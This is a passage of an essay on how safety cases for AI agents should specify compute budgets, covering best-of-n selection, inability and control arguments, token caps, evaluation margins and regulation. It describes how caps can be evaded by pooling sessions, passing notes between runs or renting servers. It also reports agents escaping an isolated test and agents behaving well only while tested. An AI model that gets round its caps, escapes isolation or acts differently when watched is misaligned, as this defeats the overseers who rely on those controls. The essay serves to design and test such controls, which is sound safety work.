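In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the base policy gives a bad answer half the time and the reward model always recognises it. Best-of-n then returns the bad answer with probability $2^{-n}$, which falls from 50% with one sample to about 6% with four. A strict limit on samples would cause most of the harm here, because it would stop the search before the bad answer became rare.

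A small amount of search can also be worse than either none or a lot. Khalaf and colleagues allow for a case in which the true reward first falls and then rises as selection gets stronger. For example, suppose a medical assistant gives one of three answers:

- advice to see a doctor, 50% of the time, with a true value of 0.5 and the lowest proxy reward;
- a confident but wrong treatment, 45% of the time, with a true value of 0 and a middling proxy reward;
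- the correct treatment, 5% of the time, with a true value of 1 and the highest proxy reward.

The average true value is 0.30 with one sample, about 0.21 with three and 0.96 with 64. Reducing the limit from 64 to 3 as a precaution would give the lowest average of any number of samples.

Too little search can cause harm even if the reward is perfect. Suppose a self-driving car's planner simulates a manoeuvre that leads to a collision 1% of the time. With 20 simulations, there is an 82% chance that none contains a collision, so the planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe. With 1,000 simulations, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. MONA's shorter training horizon can prevent some reward hacks that take several steps, but limiting this planner to 20 simulations would make the car more dangerous.

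## What a safety case must specify about the budget

A limit of 20 simulations can make a self-driving car more dangerous, so a small compute budget is not evidence of safety on its own. A developer relying on a limit has to explain which harm it prevents and how. Engineers in other industries present this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough where it will be used. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to maintain the document from the start of development until they decommission the system.

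Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough, such as a chance below one in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments and the evidence support the claim that the system meets this objective. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the claim holds. A reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

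A safety case should state the agent's compute budget in its scope, because the same model can follow a different policy under a different budget. It should also state the budget in its evidence, because every test of the agent ran under some budget.

### Inability arguments and the budget inside them

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four reasons to think an AI system won't cause a catastrophe, and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or never steals (trustworthiness), or if the head of a credible security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

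An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, and Clymer and colleagues include settings in which the system runs on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. A compute limit that the developer imposes is more like a control measure. By their definitions, "this agent is safe because its compute is capped" is therefore a control argument, even though much of the evidence for it concerns what the agent can't do.

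Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could build an inability argument about hacking.

1. Choose the easiest ways in which the system could cause serious harm. In their example, a technical non-expert uses it to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. Choose proxy tasks that are safe to test and that predict success at the real thing, such as finding a hidden piece of text in a protected system.
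3. Find out how well people at different skill levels do on these tasks, and set a threshold. The non-expert with the AI system shouldn't reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. Test the system and show that it stays below the threshold, and that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

The compute budget matters most in the final step. Goemans and colleagues discuss better prompts, tools, fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work as an agent). They say evaluators should ideally keep trying to improve the system's performance until they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement. If capability is still rising steeply with the token budget, a larger budget is such an approach, so a test that stops there doesn't meet the standard. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that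 the system does badly. The same pressure could lead them to choose a small budget.

For an inability argument, the budget should be at least as much as a realistic attacker could spend, which isn't a large sum. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which an amateur could afford.

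Buhl and colleagues expected that inability arguments would eventually stop working as models became more capable. This has already happened for some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues note that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A developer can't claim that such a model is unable to carry out these attacks, but might still claim that it can't do so within a limited budget.

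### The argument from a compute cap

Let $B$ be an amount of compute. The argument that an agent is safe because its compute is capped has five premises.

1. The harm needs more than $B$.
2. The agent's cap is at most $B$.
3. The cap holds.
4. Nobody can get past $B$ by pooling what separate copies, retries or stored results have used.
5. $B$ stays valid as methods improve.

If all five are true, the agent can't cause this particular harm. A developer who states only the cap has provided evidence for one of them.

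### Does the harm need more than $B$?

Some harms need almost no computation. An agent can delete a customer's database with a single command, and no useful token cap would prevent that. A safety argument based on the budget can work only for harms that take long planning or many steps, such as taking over a company's network.

The evidence for those harms consists mostly of failed attempts. AISI found that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A model's failure with 2.5 million tokens, a twelfth of that amount, supports no claim about what it could do with 30 million.

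The figure of 30 million tokens describes the models and agent design that AISI tested, so it doesn't prove that the attack needs that many. A better model or better instructions might need far fewer. Nobody has mathematically proved a minimum for such tasks.

The best reply is that the pattern across many tasks makes success with very few tokens unlikely. AISI reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. If a harm would take experts weeks to cause, a cap of 2.5 million tokens is well below what current agents need. But individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI expects that the token counts may change as models improve.

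Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the harmful task. In The Last Ones, for example, evaluators can count how many of the 32 steps an agent completes. An agent that never gets past step 4 is much further from the harm than one that reaches step 30, although both fail to finish.

### Does the cap limit the right quantity, and does it hold?

A cap can look smaller than $B$ only because it uses a different unit. Suppose tests support a $B$ of 3 million total tokens, and the developer caps the agent at 1 million output tokens. An agent that rereads all its earlier text on every turn can use more than 3 million total tokens while still far below its output limit. The developer can avoid this by stating the cap in the same unit as the test results.

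Even a count of total tokens leaves out the work that an agent passes to other programs. An agent can use a few hundred tokens to write a script that tries a billion passwords, and running the script may take hours of processor time. METR recommends that a measure of spending include all costs, such as those of running experiments. The budget for an agent with a command line therefore needs to limit processor time as well as tokens.

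The cap might not hold, because many people could change or bypass it. An employee might raise it for an important customer, or a thief might copy the model and run it elsewhere. The agent itself might rent a server or send part of its task to another model. The best support for the claim that the cap holds is a meter that the agent can't reach and that stops it at the limit, together with evidence that people and capable models have tried and failed to get around the meter. There is no good defense of the claim for a model whose weights are public, since anyone can run a copy without the cap.

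In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to reach the internet and contact agents that they are meant to be isolated from. A developer could test a token meter in the same way, by having the agent try to get around it.

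### Can someone pool the spending?

Suppose an attempt at a harmful task succeeds 2% of the time. The probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

Capping each attempt doesn't change this figure. The attacker also doesn't need a way to pick the right answer from 100 candidates, because they can usually tell when a break-in has succeeded.

A small test can easily miss such a risk. With five attempts per task, the number McFadyen and colleagues used, an evaluator would see no success 90% of the time. Five failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The chance of any success in 100 attempts stays below 5% only if the success rate per attempt is below about one in 2,000. An evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row to show that.

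The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A 2% average over many tasks may mean that the agent always succeeds at one task in 50 and never at the others. In that case, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task is still only 2%. Developers should therefore report success rates for each task as well as the average.

Failed attempts can also alert someone who ends the attack. If each failure has a 5% chance of doing so, the probability of ever succeeding falls from near certainty to about 29%. This argument holds for a well-defended network, but not if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the target's software.

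Repeated attempts can be a better use of tokens than one long attempt. AISI and Irregular give the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If the 5% applied equally to every attempt, 25 attempts with 2 million tokens each would have a 72% chance of at least one success, for the same total of 50 million.

Some tasks require one long line of work, so independent short attempts all fail. But if an agent writes notes before it reaches its limit, a user can overcome this obstacle by starting a new session with those notes. Twelve sessions of 2.5 million tokens add up to 30 million. Some information would be lost between sessions, but the long runs in the AISI studies also depended on summaries of earlier work.

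The developer can respond by capping each customer's total compute and deleting the agent's files after each session, but a customer can still copy the agent's notes by hand. A careful developer will assume that one customer can pool all the compute one account allows, and will ask how many accounts the same person could open.

### Does $B$ stay valid?

Suppose a harm needs $N$ tokens today and better methods divide this number by $g$ every year. The cap $B$ stays below the requirement for

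$$t = \frac{\log(N/B)}{\log g}$$

years. With $N$ at 30 million, $B$ at 2.5 million and $g = 3$, that is about 27 months. With $g = 10$, it is 13 months. These rates are only illustrations, and nobody can know next year's rate in advance.

New models need their own safety case, but people also find better prompts and scaffolding for existing models. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer's testers are unlikely to discover the best scaffolding for any given task, so outsiders may later get better results from the same model with the same budget.

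Buhl and colleagues suggest including a buffer for such improvements. In their sketch, the safety case allows for a year of expected progress in scaffolding and prompting, and for some additional training. Once progress exceeds the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. This is a reasonable reply if the developer can still withdraw the agent or lower its cap.

### What to specify, and why

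Given these objections, developers need to state the unit and scope of the cap, because a limit per task doesn't limit a month's use. They also need to state how many runs can happen at once and what carries over between them, because this determines how much compute a user can pool. They should name everyone who can raise the cap, since the argument no longer applies once someone raises it. They also have to set an expiry date for $B$, because it won't stay valid forever.

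If the agent plans by search, its developers should also report its planning horizon, its search depth and the number of simulations or candidate answers, because total compute doesn't identify the policy. In Extended Tiger, two planners chose very different actions even though both had the same horizon and ran 25,000 simulations. For best-of-n selection, the number of samples also limits how much selection can raise the probability of a rare harm.

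Task length matters in a similar way for a language model agent, which may behave well for 50 steps but not for 5,000. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It concluded that evaluations are most useful when their runs are as long as those in real use.

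The specification should include tools and scaffolding because they change how much an agent can do with each token. Goemans and colleagues note that a web browser, better scaffolding or fine-tuning can dramatically improve a model's performance. If the deployed agent has a tool that the tested agent lacked, the test may underestimate the risk even if it used the right number of tokens.

The margin is the largest tested budget divided by the largest budget that anyone can use in deployment. If the margin is below 1, some users can use a larger budget than any the developer has tested. Even a margin of 2 may not be enough, because AISI found that every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the example of a rise from 5% to 30%, each doubling added about 5.4 points, and a margin of 2 covers only one doubling.

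A large margin is less important if the curve has levelled off, but a plateau is hard to demonstrate. With 100 attempts at each of two budgets, chance alone typically changes the difference between the measured success rates by about 4 points, so a rise from 5% to 10% could easily go unnoticed. Limits on turns or time can also flatten a curve, so developers should report why the runs ended. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it defines by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

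Developers also have to decide what happens when the budget runs out. Suppose an agent is moving medical records to a new database and deletes each batch of originals before it checks the copies. If it reaches its token limit between the two steps, a cap meant to prevent harm has left unchecked copies and no originals. The agent could reserve some tokens to finish or undo its current step, and a separate program could restore the last safe state if the agent stops without doing so.

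Finally, the safety case should specify what information the agent will have about its budget in deployment. METR recommends telling agents their budget. If evaluators tell an agent that it has 2 million tokens and then let it continue to 30 million, they may underestimate what it could do with the larger budget. They should tell the agent the actual limit at each budget they test.

### The specification for one agent

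Suppose a company offers businesses an agent, built on a small language model, that maintains their servers. The developer needs to rule out that a customer without hacking skills could use the agent to take over another company's network, and tests for this with a simulated 32-step attack. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and scope | Tokens read and written by the model: 2 million per task, 10 million per customer per day, 600 million per customer before the safety case expires |
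| Horizon, depth and sample count | At most 300 turns per task; no search tree; one candidate action per turn |
| Serial and parallel use | Five tasks per customer per day, at once or in sequence; customers can copy results into later tasks |
| Tools and scaffolding | Command line with 30 minutes of processor time per task; no access to other models; the same scaffolding as in the tests |
| Who can raise the cap | Two named managers at the developer, acting together; any increase requires a new safety case |
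| Margin | Tests with up to 1 billion tokens, in chains of tasks with notes carried over: 1.67 times the customer's total |
| Evidence of a plateau | An average of 3, 7, 9 and 9 steps completed with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens; no run ended because of a turn or time limit |
| When the budget runs out | The agent stops; a separate program restores the last working configuration and informs the customer |
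| Whether the agent knows its budget | Yes, in tests and in deployment |
| Expiry | After 60 days, or earlier if the model, tools or scaffolding change, or if anyone gets the agent past step 15 |

Under the cap of 2 million tokens per task, one customer can still use 600 million tokens in 60 days by running 300 tasks and carrying the results from each task to the next. Models needed 30 million tokens for The Last Ones, which is more than the cap allows for one task but far less than the customer's total. If the simulated attack is about as hard as The Last Ones, the customer has enough tokens to cause the harm, and the argument from the cap fails.

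The safety case has to rely mainly on evidence that the model itself fails with up to 1 billion tokens. The cap is still useful because the developer can use it to decide how far to test. Budgets of this size aren't unusual for a determined user. AISI mentions that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

A developer might claim that a customer who uses the whole allowance in one chain has less than a 1% chance of success. To support this claim with 95% confidence, the developer needs 299 independent runs without a success. At $60 per 50 million tokens, the upper end of what AISI's runs cost, these runs would cost about $360,000.

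The customer could also make 300 separate attempts. To keep the total chance of success below 1%, each attempt must have at most about a 1 in 30,000 chance of succeeding. Showing this would take about 90,000 attempts without a success and cost roughly $215,000. Even then, ten malicious customers could together have an almost 10% chance of success.

Counting completed steps provides more information from fewer runs. Thirty failed runs on their own are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5%. If none of the 30 runs gets past step 12, the success rate is probably much lower, because the agent would have to complete 20 more steps that it has never reached. This assumes the later steps are at least as hard as the earlier ones, which the developer would need to check.

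### What developers and regulators ask for

Developers have recently begun to apply safety cases to training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment.

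This extension affects the budget too, because an agent in training may run in many copies with more tokens than any customer will get. A safety case that specifies only the deployed budget would not cover training.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares leading developers' policies, evaluations typically take place before deployment, during training and after deployment. Specifying when to test isn't enough, since a developer could test at all three stages with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and miss the same capability each time.

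In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with a Californian law on frontier AI and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The safety and security chapter of the European code calls for enough compute for long evaluation runs, parallel runs and repeats, but doesn't set a number of tokens. Leaving the number out is probably sensible for a general code, because a fixed number would soon be out of date, but the developer then has to justify how much compute is enough for each model.

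AISI asks evaluators to report their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Some organisations already do this, but AISI says the practice isn't yet consistent. AISI's list covers only the test budget, so a safety case must also state the deployment budget and compare the two.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made a very different proposal in *Science* in 2024. They would regulate long-term planning agents, which choose plans that serve a goal over a long period, by the resources used to build them. They argue that safety tests of sufficiently capable agents of this kind would be either dangerous or uninformative, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. They think developers shouldn't be allowed to build agents that capable.

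Their approach has a clear advantage over a cap on a running agent, because regulators can check the resources before the agent exists and nobody has to trust a meter afterwards. However, training resources are an imprecise guide to what an agent can do. In Jones's experiments with Hex, agents with a tenth of the training compute reached the same strength with about 15 times as much search. If only training compute were limited, a developer could make up some of the difference by giving the agent more search when it runs. Training methods also improve, so a threshold for building an agent needs an expiry date, just as a token cap does.

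### The case against a long specification

The most practical objection is cost. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the cost of managing risks well from the cost of documenting that work, and suggest that templates and shared standards can reduce the documentation cost. But a company would still have to pay for tests like those of the server agent, which would cost more than half a million dollars and expire after 60 days. A small company might give up on the safety case or on the product.

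Most of the specification takes little extra work, because the developer has to choose a unit, a cap, a set of tools and a stopping rule before the agent can run at all. The margin and the evidence of a plateau take more, but the developer can adjust these to the severity of the harm. An agent that sorts mail, for example, doesn't need 299 runs with a billion tokens. AISI hopes to find ways to predict performance at large budgets from runs with smaller ones, although it regards this as an open question.

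A more serious objection is false precision. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for acceptable risk because a number would suggest more rigour than current methods can provide. Buhl and colleagues report that critics in other industries say safety cases create a false sense of assurance. A completed form could make this worse, because a reviewer who reads that the margin is 1.67 may forget to ask whether the simulated network resembles a real one.

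A token limit is a setting, so we can know it exactly even when the probability of harm is very uncertain. Leaving it out of the safety case would prevent the reviewer from knowing which agent the developer tested, without making the developer's conclusion any more modest.

To guard against complacency, Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts prepare a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, and that the evaluators consider it alongside the safety case. The idea goes back to Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft. For the server agent, these experts would have the same 600 million tokens as a customer and could decide how to use them. If the developer had tested only single long chains, the experts might begin with 300 short attempts.
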